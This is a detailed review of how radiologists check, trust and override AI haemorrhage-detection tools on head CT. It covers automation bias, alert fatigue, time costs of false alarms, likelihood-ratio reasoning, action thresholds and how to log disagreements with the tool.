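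The extra false reports are consistent with radiologists sometimes accepting false alarms. But the investigators did not assign scans to the two periods at random, and different patients or staff could explain a change this small. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a Prospective CT Study Reveals About Adjunctive AI for Triage* adds that neither the neuroradiologists nor the emergency radiologists, as separate groups, performed significantly differently with the tool than without it. It also shows a small bleed in a 25-year-old man that the tool missed and the radiologist reported, so a negative result from the tool did not always stop a radiologist from reporting a bleed.

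The study could have understated automation bias in the period when radiologists saw the AI's results. A panel reviewed every scan on which the radiologist's report and the AI disagreed, but only some of those on which they agreed. If a radiologist accepted a false alarm from the AI, or missed a bleed after the AI had missed it, her report agreed with the AI and the panel might never have looked at the scan.

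Aidoc criticised the study in Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*. Its vice-president for clinical research, Jerome Avondo, argued that the tool is mainly a safety net for rare cases, that a study at one centre is too narrow a test, and that the company has since updated the algorithm. The tool could be catching a few bleeds that radiologists would otherwise miss. A gain of 0.3 percentage points in sensitivity would mean detecting 3 more of every 1,000 bleeds, but the study was too small to distinguish a gain that small from chance.

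Avondo also objected to the measure of speed, because radiologists often phone urgent findings through before they finish the report. The objection is fair, since turnaround to a final report is a poor measure of when the treating doctors hear of a bleed. The investigators themselves suspected that the pop-up, which sat outside the worklist, slowed the work, according to Radiology Business. O’Neill, Xi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reprioritization of the Reading Worklist Using Artificial Intelligence*, found faster turnaround for head CTs with ICH when software moved flagged scans up the worklist itself. The Alabama result is therefore weak evidence against tools that reorder the worklist.

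Other live studies have mostly measured speed or, like the one in Moscow, lacked a comparison with unaided radiologists. *Impact of a computed tomography-based artificial intelligence software on radiologists’ workflow* covers 956 scans that two radiologists read over 70 days. They reached scans with bleeding sooner once the software was in place, with no loss of accuracy. However, two people are too few to show how radiologists in general respond to errors. *Real-World Impact of an AI-Driven Teleradiology Workflow for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a 2025 preprint, measures how quickly radiologists assess and report scans.

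Breast screening has better evidence from live use. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, with the same specificity. Yet wrong advice greatly worsened mammogram reading in the experiments.

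### Why experiments and live studies can disagree

A tool can mislead radiologists on the scans it gets wrong without changing their average performance. Suppose 100 patients at a hospital using the illustrative tool have a bleed, and the tool flags 90 and misses 10. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Bleeds the radiologist reports | Of the 90 the tool flags | Of the 10 the tool misses | Of all 100 |
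|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 87 | 9 | 96 |
| With the tool | 89 | 7 | 96 |

A radiologist with 96 per cent sensitivity might find two more bleeds because of the tool's flags and miss two others because of its clear results. Her overall sensitivity would not change, so a live study that reported only this figure would show no effect. An experiment restricted to the ten bleeds that the tool missed would show her sensitivity falling from 90 to 70 per cent.

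*Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* reports that, with AI, inexperienced residents corrected a wrong diagnosis in 4.1 per cent of children but abandoned a correct one in 1.5 per cent. The net gain of 2.6 percentage points is worthwhile, but for about every eight children whose diagnosis improved, three received a worse one.

Experiments include many AI errors because otherwise they would need thousands of scans. The tool made at least one error in half the scans in Kim and colleagues' test, in 12 of the 40 in Dratsch's and in 28 of the 60 in Taib's. The illustrative haemorrhage tool makes about 7 errors in 100 scans in a hospital where 10 per cent of scans contain bleeding. Averages from these experiments therefore overstate the total harm to expect in practice.

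But it may underestimate how readily a radiologist follows any particular AI error. In daily work, she has good reason to relax with a tool that is right on 93 scans in 100, whereas readers who see obvious mistakes every few minutes may become suspicious. Kim and colleagues tried to prevent this suspicion by first showing their readers five correct findings. Nobody has shown whether that produces the same trust as months of daily use.

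Readers in experiments also know that their mistakes will not harm patients, which could make them careless. However, Kim and colleagues suspect that their readers searched more thoroughly than usual because they were told to look for aneurysms. Many readers are also new to the tool and have not learned which of its false alarms recur. A radiologist who has seen it flag calcified choroid plexus twenty times will probably dismiss the next such flag in seconds. In live work, she may also have older scans to check and a colleague to ask. *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?*, by Enesco, includes a similar point from Savage about unpredictable influences in live settings.

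### What carries over to head CT

AI-REACT's main result is that AI marks can raise sensitivity and lower specificity at the same time. It tested head CT directly, so this result doesn't have to be extrapolated from another kind of scan. Specificity also fell in Alabama, though by much less. Neither figure is enough to predict the change in a particular hospital, which also depends on the tool, the patients and how well the radiologists read without AI.

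The 19.8 per cent figure from Dratsch's experiment should not be applied to head CT, because it comes from a different kind of decision and from advice that investigators had deliberately made wrong. Sánchez treats evidence that reliance on AI harms performance as a signal that needs confirming, because it comes from single studies or limited designs. The size of the effect does seem to need confirming, but its existence is harder to doubt because it has now appeared in work on aneurysms, mammograms and tissue samples.

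Experience probably gives some protection against wrong AI answers, but a department can't rely on it. Neuroradiologists resisted the AI's false aneurysm findings, and in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an online experiment with pathology experts, experience also seemed to reduce dependence on the AI. But the very experienced mammogram readers lost nearly half their accuracy when the AI was wrong, and seniority made no clear difference in AI-REACT. A resident covering head CT at night has the most to gain from a correct flag but is also the most likely to believe a false one.

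The consequences of believing a false alarm also differ. A false aneurysm may lead a radiologist to order an unnecessary MRI, while a false bleed can leave a patient without an anticoagulant within the hour. However, some false alarms on head CT are much easier to recognise than a small vessel that closely resembles an aneurysm.

The largest gap in the evidence is that neither AI-REACT nor the 2023 head CT experiment reports readers' sensitivity, with and without the AI's result, on scans where the tool missed a bleed. The breast screeners' fall from 71 to 39 per cent is a reason to worry about thin subdural bleeds, which both tools and tired readers miss, but it can't be used to estimate the effect on detecting them. Researchers could test this directly by giving radiologists head CTs with such bleeds, mixed with enough ordinary scans to keep AI errors rare, and comparing how they search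 with and without a clear result. It would be worth repeating the test with draft reports, because "no acute haemorrhage" in a finished sentence may discourage further looking more than an empty worklist symbol does.

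## What do time pressure and false alarms do to the checking?

A radiologist can search a head CT for blood in little more than a minute. In *Duration and accuracy of automated stroke CT workflow*, thirteen readers, from residents to neuroradiologists, took an average of 69 seconds to do this, and the software took 65. Reviewing all the images took radiologists an average of 177 seconds in a simulated trial, according to AuntMinnie's *AI algorithm can triage head CT exams for urgent review*. The whole job takes much longer because the radiologist also has to compare older scans and write the report. *Time Is Money* gives an average of 14.9 minutes for 135 head CT reports timed during normal work. An extra minute spent on a false alarm therefore adds little to the whole job, but it nearly doubles the time spent looking for blood.

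Radiologists are often interrupted while reading scans. *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation* cites workflow analyses in which radiologists were interrupted every 4 to 12 minutes during working hours, mostly with a medical question. On a 12-hour overnight shift, radiologists took an average of 72 phone calls, or one every ten minutes. At those rates, a 15-minute read will usually include at least one interruption.

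Interruptions take up time and also disrupt a radiologist's search. *Distraction in diagnostic radiology* describes an experiment in which readers took longer over stacks of images when the investigators interrupted them, because, as eye tracking showed, they had forgotten which areas they had already searched. A radiologist who is halfway round the inner edge of the skull when the phone rings will either repeat part of the search or leave a gap in it. Discrepancies between radiologists are also more common in periods with more calls, though the reason is unclear.

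AI output can affect both how long a scan waits and how long it takes to read. A symbol in the worklist shortens only the wait. An overlay may lead the radiologist to a bleed sooner, but if it marks something harmless, she spends extra time ruling out blood there. A negative result saves reading time only if it makes her search less carefully, which defeats the purpose of checking.

### One national network, timed and surveyed

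Teleradiologists read scans that hospitals elsewhere send them. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) reports how a haemorrhage tool performed on 61,704 consecutive head CTs in one American network. Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues (2024) identify the network as the Department of Veterans Affairs' and the tool as Avicenna.ai's CINA in *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)*. The tool returned an error on 3,383 of the scans, so the radiologist had no AI answer to check on about one scan in 18.

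On the other 58,321 scans, the tool had a sensitivity of 75.6 per cent and a specificity of 92.1 per cent. Because only 2.7 per cent of the scans showed bleeding, the tool raised 4,464 false alarms and only 1,192 correct flags, a PPV of 21.1 per cent. It missed 384 bleeds. The tool was judged against the radiologist's own report, although two senior radiologists cross-checked the AI outputs, according to Weissflog and colleagues.

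| Scans | Number | Average read | Median read |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bleed, before the tool | 49,007 | 8 min 25 s | 6 min 48 s |
| No bleed, tool returned a clear result | 52,281 | 8 min 38 s | 6 min 53 s |
| No bleed, tool raised a false alarm | 4,464 | 9 min 40 s | 8 min 7 s |
| Bleed, tool flagged it | 1,192 | 13 min 34 s | 12 min 30 s |
| Bleed, tool missed it | 384 | 14 min 23 s | 13 min 35 s |

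Radiologists spent an average of 62 seconds longer on a scan with a false alarm than on a bleed-free scan that the tool had cleared. This extra time added up to about 77 hours over the 14-month test, or nearly four minutes for every correct flag.

The flag may not account for the whole minute, because the false alarms often occurred on scans with calcification, strokes, artefacts or postoperative changes, which probably take longer to read anyway. Running the tool on scans from before its introduction would show how long radiologists took over similar ones without a flag. Scans with bleeds that the tool missed took 49 seconds longer than those with bleeds it flagged, perhaps because the radiologists hesitated when the tool hadn't flagged the bleed, or perhaps because the bleeds were fainter.

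The tool's clear results did not appear to save time. Bleed-free scans that the tool had cleared took an average of 13 seconds longer than bleed-free scans had taken before the tool was introduced. If the tool caused that difference, it would add up to about 189 hours, more than twice the time added by false alarms. But the staff, the patients or the number of images per scan could also have changed between the two periods.

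The investigators conclude that in a busy service with few bleeds, the lost time may outweigh the tool's benefits. The warning is reasonable, but the read times measure only the delay. The benefit depends on how many bleeds the radiologists would have missed without the flags.

Two years later, *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reported on an anonymous survey of 65 radiologists who had used the tool in the same network.

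| Statement (paraphrased) | Radiologists who agreed |
|---|---|
| False alarms are rare enough to be acceptable | 12 (18.5%) |
| The time they cost outweighs the tool's benefits | 22 (33.8%) |
| The tool has shortened my reads | 7 (10.8%) |
| I trust the tool when it agrees with me | 33 (50.8%) |
| I trust the tool when it conflicts with my first impression | 2 (3.1%) |
| I look less closely after a clear result | 4 (6.2%) |
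| Frequent false alarms make me second-guess myself | 20 (30.8%) |
| The tool makes me less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift | 23 (35.4%) |

The count combines neutral answers with disagreement, so those who did not agree were not necessarily opposed. Still, the small number who reported faster reads is consistent with the timings, which showed no time saved. Neuroradiologists were more likely than the others to think the tool's false alarms outweighed its benefits (12 of 23, against 10 of 42), perhaps because they expect to find the bleeds without it.

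Only 21 of the 65 agreed that the tool identifies most bleeds, although it had flagged three-quarters of them in the earlier measurement. Del Gaizo and colleagues link this to an "accuracy paradox" described by other researchers, in which a fairly accurate tool seems inaccurate because most of its alerts are false. Radiologists notice each false alarm but have no reason to notice when the tool correctly clears a normal scan.

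Radiologists who distrust the tool when it disagrees with them are usually right. About one flag in five was correct, and a flag is even less likely to be correct once a competent reader has looked and seen nothing. But a radiologist can doubt a flag and still go back to the slices it marks. The survey had no question about this, so the 3.1 per cent shows how rarely radiologists trusted the tool over their own reading, but not how often they rechecked the scan.

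The 6.2 per cent of radiologists who admitted looking less closely after a clear result is a weak guide to how many did. People may be reluctant to admit this, even anonymously, or may not realise they do it. Eye tracking of the breast screeners recorded a change in searching that a questionnaire could easily miss. Del Gaizo and colleagues therefore warn against treating the figure as a measurement of behaviour. They had not formally validated the questionnaire, and radiologists with strong opinions may have been keener to answer it.

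Both studies also concern a single tool in a single organisation. If the tool's specificity had been 99 per cent and everything else unchanged, the same network would have had about 570 false alarms instead of 4,464, and a PPV of about 68 per cent. Radiologists who use a more specific product, or who work where bleeding is more common, may have much less reason to complain.

### A worklist with few false alarms

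At a hospital in Seoul, a different tool changed the order in which radiologists read scans without affecting their accuracy. *Impact of a computed tomography-based artificial intelligence software on radiologists’ workflow* covers 541 brain CT scans that two general radiologists read before the software was introduced and 415 they read afterwards. The software showed a probability of haemorrhage, from 0 to 100, beside each scan in the worklist. The radiologists, who did not know they were being studied, chose which scan to open next.

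Before the change, the radiologists mostly read scans in order of arrival. Kendall's tau between arrival order and reading order, which is 1 when the two match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated, fell from 0.61 to 0.01. The median position of a bleed in the day's reading moved from about seventh to first or second, and the share of bleeds they read in the first quarter of the day's list rose from 49 to 76 per cent. Their accuracy was 99 per cent in both periods.

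The software missed two bleeds and raised four false alarms, and the radiologists reported all six scans correctly. Six errors are too few to show that others would not mislead them. The tool's PPV works out at 92 per cent, so they had far less reason to grow weary of it than radiologists in the veterans' network had with theirs. The figure is high partly because the study excluded 273 follow-up scans and 140 with severe metal artefacts, on which the software might well have raised more false alarms.

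The turnaround times are harder to interpret. The average wait from scan to final report fell from 1,610 to 1,145 minutes, but it also fell for scans without bleeding, and moving scans with bleeding forward can't by itself speed up the scans behind them. The first period, from 1 December to 4 January, included the holidays, and the second had about a quarter fewer scans. The figures for the first period are also inconsistent. The paper gives averages of 1,452 minutes for scans with bleeding and 2,084 for those without, which would make the overall average about 2,000, not 1,610. The investigators called the comparison preliminary and relied on the reading order instead, which was the better choice. Even with the software, scans with bleeding waited an average of 14.5 hours for a final report, so the study provides little evidence about reading under time pressure.

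Reordering the worklist helps less where radiologists already open scans quickly. In *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, flags from Aidoc's software led radiologists to open inpatient and outpatient scans sooner, but the gain for emergency scans was not statistically significant. In Alabama, where the flag appeared in a pop-up outside the worklist, turnaround did not improve.

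### How ignoring flags becomes a habit

Alert fatigue is a weaker response to alerts after many of them have proved false or unimportant. It can develop in a radiologist who is neither tired nor careless, as a reasonable lesson from experience.

A flag changes the report only if it is correct and marks a bleed that the radiologist would have missed. The average number of flags she must check to find one such bleed is

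1 ÷ (PPV × share of flagged bleeds she would have missed alone).

Suppose a radiologist working without AI would miss 2 per cent of the bleeds that a tool correctly flags, slightly more than the Alabama radiologists missed without AI. In the veterans' network, 21 per cent of flags were correct, so about one flag in 240 would catch a bleed she would have missed. For the Seoul tool, 92 per cent were correct, so it would be one in 54. If each false alarm adds 62 seconds, the veterans' network would need a little over three hours of extra reading for each additional bleed caught.

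For patients, catching a bleed that would otherwise have gone unreported is probably worth three hours of a radiologist's time. But during a busy shift, she saves a minute each time she skips the check, and she can skip it a couple of hundred times, on average, before anyone comes to harm. Even then she may never hear about it, so her experience keeps reinforcing the habit of skipping.

Ignoring flags out of habit does harm mainly when the radiologist has missed the finding herself. If the tool marks a large clot, she reports it even if she ignores the flag. But when she has looked and seen nothing, a correct flag looks just like the false alarms. Suppose the tool flags a thin rim of blood along the falx of the 76-year-old who fell. If the last twenty flags in that place were thickened dura, she may glance at the overlay and move on, leaving him on his anticoagulant despite the bleed.

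A radiologist who dismisses a flag after looking at the marked spot and recognising a familiar mimic has checked it, but one who no longer looks has not. Their reports differ only when a flag is correct.

Del Gaizo and colleagues cite research on alerts elsewhere in health care, which supports the idea that a high number of alerts can make clinicians less responsive. Evidence from head CT is more indirect. Alert fatigue could explain why Moscow radiologists missed the 12 bleeds that had been correctly flagged, but nobody knows the actual reason. The American survey recorded opinions only once, so it can't show whether responses to alerts weakened over time.

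False alarms can also have the opposite effect. Nearly a third of the surveyed radiologists said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions, and a few wrote that flags led to unnecessary consultations. When a radiologist asks a colleague about a calcified falx, for example, both have to interrupt their reads.

### Results that come after the dictation

When an AI result arrives late, the radiologist can't weigh it while she is looking at the images, even if it is correct. *An Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Integrated into the Clinical Workflow* covers 6,284 head CTs from three centres. The median time to a result was 9 minutes 12 seconds at the fastest centre and 12 minutes 9 seconds at the slowest, and most of that was transfer time. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* reports that the output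 at Mardin in Turkey took 11.9 minutes on average and 18.6 at most.

The paper compares those 11.9 minutes with the radiologists' 70.9 minutes of "interpretation time", but the second figure covers the time from the images' arrival to the signed report, including the wait in the queue. Radiologists read half the bleed-free scans in the veterans' network in less than seven minutes, so the AI's output is most likely to be late on urgent scans that a radiologist opens as soon as they arrive.

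When a flag arrives late, the radiologist is probably reading another patient's scan. She has to stop, reopen the first scan and remember what she had already examined, and interruptions damage that kind of memory. If she has already signed the report, she may also have to correct it and call the treating team. Seven of the 65 radiologists in the American survey complained in their comments about late or missing output.

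Radiologists care a great deal about speed. In interviews for *From resistance to reliance*, which were not specific to head CT, all 18 participants said that how long a tool took to run and how much time it might save were key factors in whether they would use it. Most wanted the output instantly or already visible when they opened the scan. Three said they would accept some false alarms from a tool that caught findings a person might miss, provided they could check the alarms quickly.

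At Poitiers, the working arrangements delayed the AI results. Residents wrote preliminary reports between midnight and half past eight without access to them, and a senior radiologist added them the next morning. The residents missed three of the 21 bleeds on 164 night scans, and the tool detected two of those three. Mabit and colleagues calculate that sensitivity would have been 95.2 per cent for residents and software together, compared with 85.7 per cent for the residents alone. The calculation assumes that the residents would have received both flags in time, believed them, and rejected the tool's six false alarms.

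### Night work and long shifts

CT demand can rise sharply when few radiologists are on duty. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* cites increases of up to 500 per cent in CT cases during on-call hours. It also cites research in which radiologists' visual focus and accuracy declined over the working day.

However, night work does not necessarily lower the quality of reports. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, a study of emergency reports that did not involve AI, cites earlier research in which CT errors were more frequent late in the night shift. But at the study's hospital, senior radiologists corrected slightly fewer reports from the night than from the day, though the difference could be due to chance. The hospital limits shifts to 12 hours and requires 24 hours of rest before a night shift. The workload was also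 lighter at night, about 20 reports an hour compared with 26 during the day. Rest and workload may therefore affect quality more than the time of day does.

The studies from Mardin and Poitiers both include results for head CT at night, but the night readers couldn't see the AI output in either study, so the results can't show whether tired radiologists check it less well. At Mardin, the tool's own sensitivity was 94.8 per cent by day and 91.4 per cent at night. Fatigue doesn't affect software, so the drop must be due to the patients, the images, chance or the answer key, which was the duty radiologist's own report and may have been less accurate at night.

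Studies from other fields give only a rough idea of how AI might affect a radiologist's workload. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review from August 2026, includes 13 studies of software that drafts notes from conversations between doctors and patients. In a randomised trial of 238 doctors, such software made the work feel less demanding. A bleed detector may not have the same effect, because it doesn't reduce typing and it gives the radiologist another answer to check.

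A Norwegian study of breast screening, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, is more relevant because it counts the radiologist's other duties. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would halve the time radiologists spend reading screening mammograms but have only a low to moderate effect on their total workload. On-call radiologists also have duties besides interpreting images, which take up about 37 per cent of their time, so a tool that shortened all their reading by a quarter would free only about a sixth of the shift.

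## How should a disagreement between the radiologist and the AI be settled?

If the tool flags a scan on which the radiologist sees no blood, she should look again, but she doesn't yet have grounds to treat. If it clears a scan on which she sees a bleed, she should usually act at once. Her own reading makes a bleed less likely in the first case than in the second, and looking again carries far less risk than treating.

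### How far the AI's result should move her

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result counts as evidence. It is the share of scans with the finding that give the result, divided by the share of scans without the finding that give it. For the illustrative tool, the ratio is about 13 for a flag (0.90 ÷ 0.07) and about 0.11 for a clear result (0.10 ÷ 0.93). The odds of a bleed are the chance that there is one divided by the chance that there is none. The radiologist multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio.

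Suppose a radiologist has read a scan, seen no bleed, and puts the chance of one at 2 per cent. The odds are 2 to 98, or about 0.02. If the AI then flags the scan, the odds rise to about 0.26, a probability of about 21 per cent. A bleed is now about ten times as likely as she first thought, but she is still probably right that there is none.

Now suppose she sees a bleed and is 95 per cent sure of it, which is odds of 19 to 1. A clear result from the AI lowers the odds to about 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. Her chance of being wrong has risen from one in twenty to one in three, but a bleed is still more likely than not.

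Both calculations assume that the tool's errors are independent of hers. But in Geneva, the tool flagged only half of the bleeds that residents had missed. At that sensitivity, a flag would raise her estimate from 2 per cent to about 13 per cent, not 21. A clear result is also weaker evidence when she sees the kind of bleed that tools often miss. The Geneva tool found 64 per cent of fresh subdural bleeds, and at that sensitivity a clear result would lower her estimate only from 95 per cent to about 88 per cent.

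The overlay can matter more than either adjustment. Suppose it marks the falx, and thin slices show that the falx is calcified. The tool would probably have flagged that calcium whether or not there was a bleed elsewhere in the head, so the flag's likelihood ratio is close to 1 and her estimate stays at 2 per cent. The ratio of 13 is an average over all the tool's flags, and it doesn't apply once she knows that this one marks calcium. But if the overlay marks a groove that she passed over quickly, the flag is still just as strong evidence of a bleed.

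The radiologist also has to make her starting estimate before she sees the AI's flag. If she settles on 2 per cent after seeing it, she has already taken it into account, and multiplying by 13 would count the flag twice.

### When the probability is high enough to act

Whether 21 or 67 per cent is enough depends on what she is thinking of doing. Pauker and Kassirer introduced a rule for such decisions to medicine in 1975, as *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* recounts. *The threshold model revisited* describes their threshold as the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. It can be written as

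threshold = harm of needless action ÷ (harm of needless action + benefit of needed action).

*Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives an equivalent formula based on the benefit and harm of treatment. The benefit is how much treatment improves the outcome for a patient who has the disease, and the harm is how much it worsens the outcome for a patient who doesn't. If the probability of disease is p, treating has an expected gain of p times the benefit and an expected loss of (1 − p) times the harm. The threshold is the value of p at which the gain equals the loss.

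The rule explains some familiar medical habits. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy. The malaria paper extends the rule to decisions other than treatment, such as referring a patient to a higher level of care, so a radiologist can also apply it to a second look or a second opinion.

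The weights in this table are invented, but they show how far apart the thresholds can be.

| Action | Harm if needless : benefit if needed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Look again at the marked place | 1 : 90 | 1% |
| Ask a colleague | 1 : 20 | 5% |
| Reverse an anticoagulant | 1 : 2 | 33% |
| Operate on a small clot | 3 : 1 | 75% |

The weights for a second look are based on the assumptions that it takes one minute, that catching a missed bleed is worth three hours of reading time, and that a second look reveals half of the bleeds the radiologist missed. When she has missed a bleed, the expected benefit of that minute is therefore 90 minutes. Only one in 25 of the disputed flags in Moscow was right, but even that rate would justify a second look at each one.

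At 21 per cent, the radiologist should look again and may ask a colleague, but she should not recommend reversing an anticoagulant. At 67 per cent, reversal is justified, but an operation on a small clot is not. The thresholds also depend on the patient. A large clot pressing on the brainstem makes surgery far more beneficial, which lowers the threshold for it. A mechanical heart valve makes needless reversal more dangerous because clots can form on the valve.

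In the malaria paper, the treatment threshold applies only when the doctor has exhausted the available diagnostic evidence. If looking at the images for another minute could move the probability from 21 per cent to nearly 0 or nearly 100, the radiologist should do so before anyone decides about treatment.

### Flags on scans that radiologists had reported as negative

In an early test, more than half of the AI's flags on scans that radiologists had reported as clear were right. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence Tool as a Prospective Radiology Peer Reviewer* (Rao, Zohrabian and colleagues, 2019; full paper 2021) describes running a commercial tool on old head CTs at Yale. The scans date from November and December 2017, according to HealthExec. Of 6,565 scans, radiologists had reported 5,585 as free of ICH. The tool flagged 28 of those, and three neuroradiologists agreed that 16 contained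 a bleed. One of the 16 patients had come back six days later with a much larger bleed.

Rao and colleagues put the radiologists' miss rate at 1.6 per cent, which matches 16 missed out of 996 known bleeds. The true rate could be higher, because the neuroradiologists reviewed only the flagged scans. Nearly a third of the 28 flags were due to calcification or artefacts, and radiologists could easily correct these, according to Health Imaging.

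Later studies found much lower shares. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* covers 4,946 scans from a Berlin trauma centre and 17 hospitals that send it scans to read. The investigators ran Aidoc's tool on scans that radiologists had already reported without it. Where the two disagreed, a neuroradiologist decided without knowing which of them had reported a bleed. *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage* (Zia, Fletcher and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar audit of 2,916 scans in Melbourne. The table compares these audits with results from Moscow and Poitiers, where radiologists could see the tool's result before the report became final. The Poitiers counts follow from the errors that Mabit and colleagues list.

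| Place | Could radiologists see the AI result? | Flags that were right when the report was negative | Positive reports that were right when the tool gave a clear result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | No | 16 of 28 (57%) | Not studied |
| Berlin | No | 29 of 117 (25%) | 33 of 43 (77%) |
| Melbourne | No | 4 of 20 (20%) | Not studied |
| Moscow | Yes | 12 of 305 (4%) | 45 of 49 (92%) |
| Poitiers | Yes | 1 of 47 (2%) | 11 of 13 (85%) |

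As with the aneurysm tool at Northwell, the flags were right far more often where radiologists had not yet had a chance to accept the correct ones. The 57 per cent at Yale is therefore a good reason to open a flag, but it is not the chance that a flag is right once a radiologist has looked at the marked spot and recognised calcium.

*Cross-Check QA* (2023) found the same share in live work. In one American health system, software compared signed reports with Aidoc's results on high-acuity CT scans. It emailed a quality team when the report was negative, Aidoc gave a high probability of a finding, and the radiologist had never viewed Aidoc's output. Of 46 such cases, 26 (57 per cent) were real missed diagnoses. They included neck fractures and blood clots in the lungs as well as intracranial bleeds, so the share for bleeds alone could differ.

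The Yale tool also raised few false alarms. It falsely flagged at most 12 of about 5,570 scans without a known bleed, or 0.2 per cent. The illustrative tool would have raised about 390 false alarms on the same scans, and only about one flag in 28 would have been right. Radiologists in the veterans' network, where most flags were false, had good reason to distrust a tool that conflicted with their reading. At Yale's false-alarm rate, the same distrust would have meant dismissing a tool that was right more often than not.

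Yale's rate may not hold in daily use. In the Melbourne audit, the tool raised 10 clear false alarms on 2,916 scans. In the hospital's later test on 1,446 new scans, the same software raised 40, or 3.2 per cent of the scans without a bleed. Zia and colleagues do not explain the increase.

Their audit also shows that an apparent disagreement may not be real. A neuroradiologist saw blood on 9 of the 20 flagged scans. For two of them, radiologists had described the bleeding in a separate report, and in three others the blood was an expected result of surgery. Only the other four were unreported bleeds relevant to the audit, and in two of those patients later scans had already shown that the blood was gone. Another flag marked a dense spot that could have been a small contusion or some other lesion.

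Most of the 29 bleeds that the Berlin radiologists missed were also small, with 20 measuring under 5 mm. Twenty-five were on scans from evenings, nights or weekends. This is some reason to take flags more seriously out of hours, but those hours make up 73 per cent of the week, so tired or less specialised staff may explain only part of the high out-of-hours share.

### Bleeds on scans that the tool has cleared

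When radiologists reported a bleed and the AI did not, the radiologists were right between about three times in four and nine times in ten. The Berlin figure of 77 per cent is probably the fairest, because the neuroradiologist who settled the disputes could not see either answer. The Moscow study, *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, relied on experts who could see both. All three figures are above 67 per cent, which supports acting on a bleed that the radiologist can see.

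The ten false bleeding reports in Berlin are still a reason to recheck the spot while the clinical team prepares. General radiologists made seven of them and residents made three. Neuroradiologists made none, although they read far fewer of the scans.

An AI tool can miss a sizeable clot as well as a thin smear of blood. In Berlin, 17 of the 33 bleeds that the tool missed measured at least 5 mm, and the largest measured 18 mm. If a radiologist can see a large bleed on several slices and in a second plane, she should not dismiss it because the tool marked the scan as clear.

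If the radiologist is 95 per cent sure that the thin rim on the 76-year-old's scan is blood and the AI finds no bleed, she should still be 67 per cent sure after giving the AI's result full weight. She phones the emergency team and then rechecks the rim on thin slices, because waiting until she is certain could harm him more than a call she later has to correct.

### Choosing what to do

The radiologist can keep her reading, revise it, re-examine the scan, ask a colleague or request repeat imaging. Re-examination usually comes first because it is quick and often makes the other steps unnecessary. She should look at the original slices before returning to the AI's overlay. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar order at a British teleradiology company, where reviewers auditing scans looked first at the scan, then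 at the report and the AI's image.

A radiologist who sees no bleed where the tool has marked one can keep her negative reading with some confidence if she can identify what it marked. "Calcified falx, same as on the older scan" is a much better reason than "I don't see anything", because many missed bleeds are faint and a second look may miss them too. She should revise her reading if the second look shows features she would accept as blood on an unflagged scan, without counting the tool's mark as one of them.

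If the radiologist can neither confirm a bleed nor identify something that mimics one, a colleague may be able to. The colleague should read the scan before hearing her answer or the AI's. Otherwise his opinion may only repeat the answer he heard, and she will mistake it for independent support.

Repeat imaging is useful when the existing images cannot settle the question. In Berlin, 51 per cent of the scans on which radiologists and the tool disagreed had artefacts, compared with 11 per cent of those on which they agreed. If the patient moved during the scan, an immediate repeat may be enough. For a faint spot on a good scan, a repeat after several hours can be more informative, because a bleed may grow or fade while calcium stays the same. In the meantime, the treating doctors need to know about the doubt because they have to decide whether to give the next dose of an anticoagulant.

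If a flag changes the radiologist's mind after she has signed the report, she has to attach a dated correction, called an addendum. She also has to tell the treating team, who may already have acted on the original. In Melbourne, the investigators told the emergency department about the unreported bleeds and added addenda. The department then contacted the two patients who had had no follow-up scan, and neither had lasting harm. In *Cross-Check QA*, the quality team's procedure produced an addendum and a record of the communication within 24 hours of signing for 85 per cent of the confirmed misses. A day is a long time for a patient with a fresh bleed, so this procedure works better as a backup than as a replacement for opening the flag during the read.

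### What to record

The report should state the finding, how certain the radiologist is of it, and whom she told and when. A separate departmental log can record the disagreement, including the tool's result, any place it marked, when the result arrived, her reading before she saw it, what she did next, and why. For the man who fell, the entry might read "Clear result 03:10. Left subdural, 3 mm, seen before AI result and confirmed on coronal images. Bleed reported, emergency team phoned 03:14." Somebody should add the outcome once a repeat scan or an operation has shown which reading was right.

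The radiologist should log the flags she rejects as well as those she accepts. Without an entry, nobody can tell whether she examined a flag and dismissed it or never opened it. Recording a rejection may feel risky, since 21 of the 65 radiologists surveyed by Del Gaizo and colleagues said they felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the tool. But the log also shows the team that runs the tool which false alarms and misses recur.

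### Measuring whether overrides are right

An override rate shows how often radiologists reject the tool's answer, but not how often they are right to. A department needs two measures for that:

- errors corrected: of all the wrong AI results, the share for which the final report was right;
- correct results rejected: of all the correct AI results, the share for which the final report was wrong.

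The measures should be considered together, because a radiologist who always did the opposite of what the tool suggested would correct every error but also reject every correct result. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish detecting the AI's errors from the more demanding goal of appropriate reliance, in which people intervene on wrong outputs and trust correct ones, so that they do not add errors of their own.

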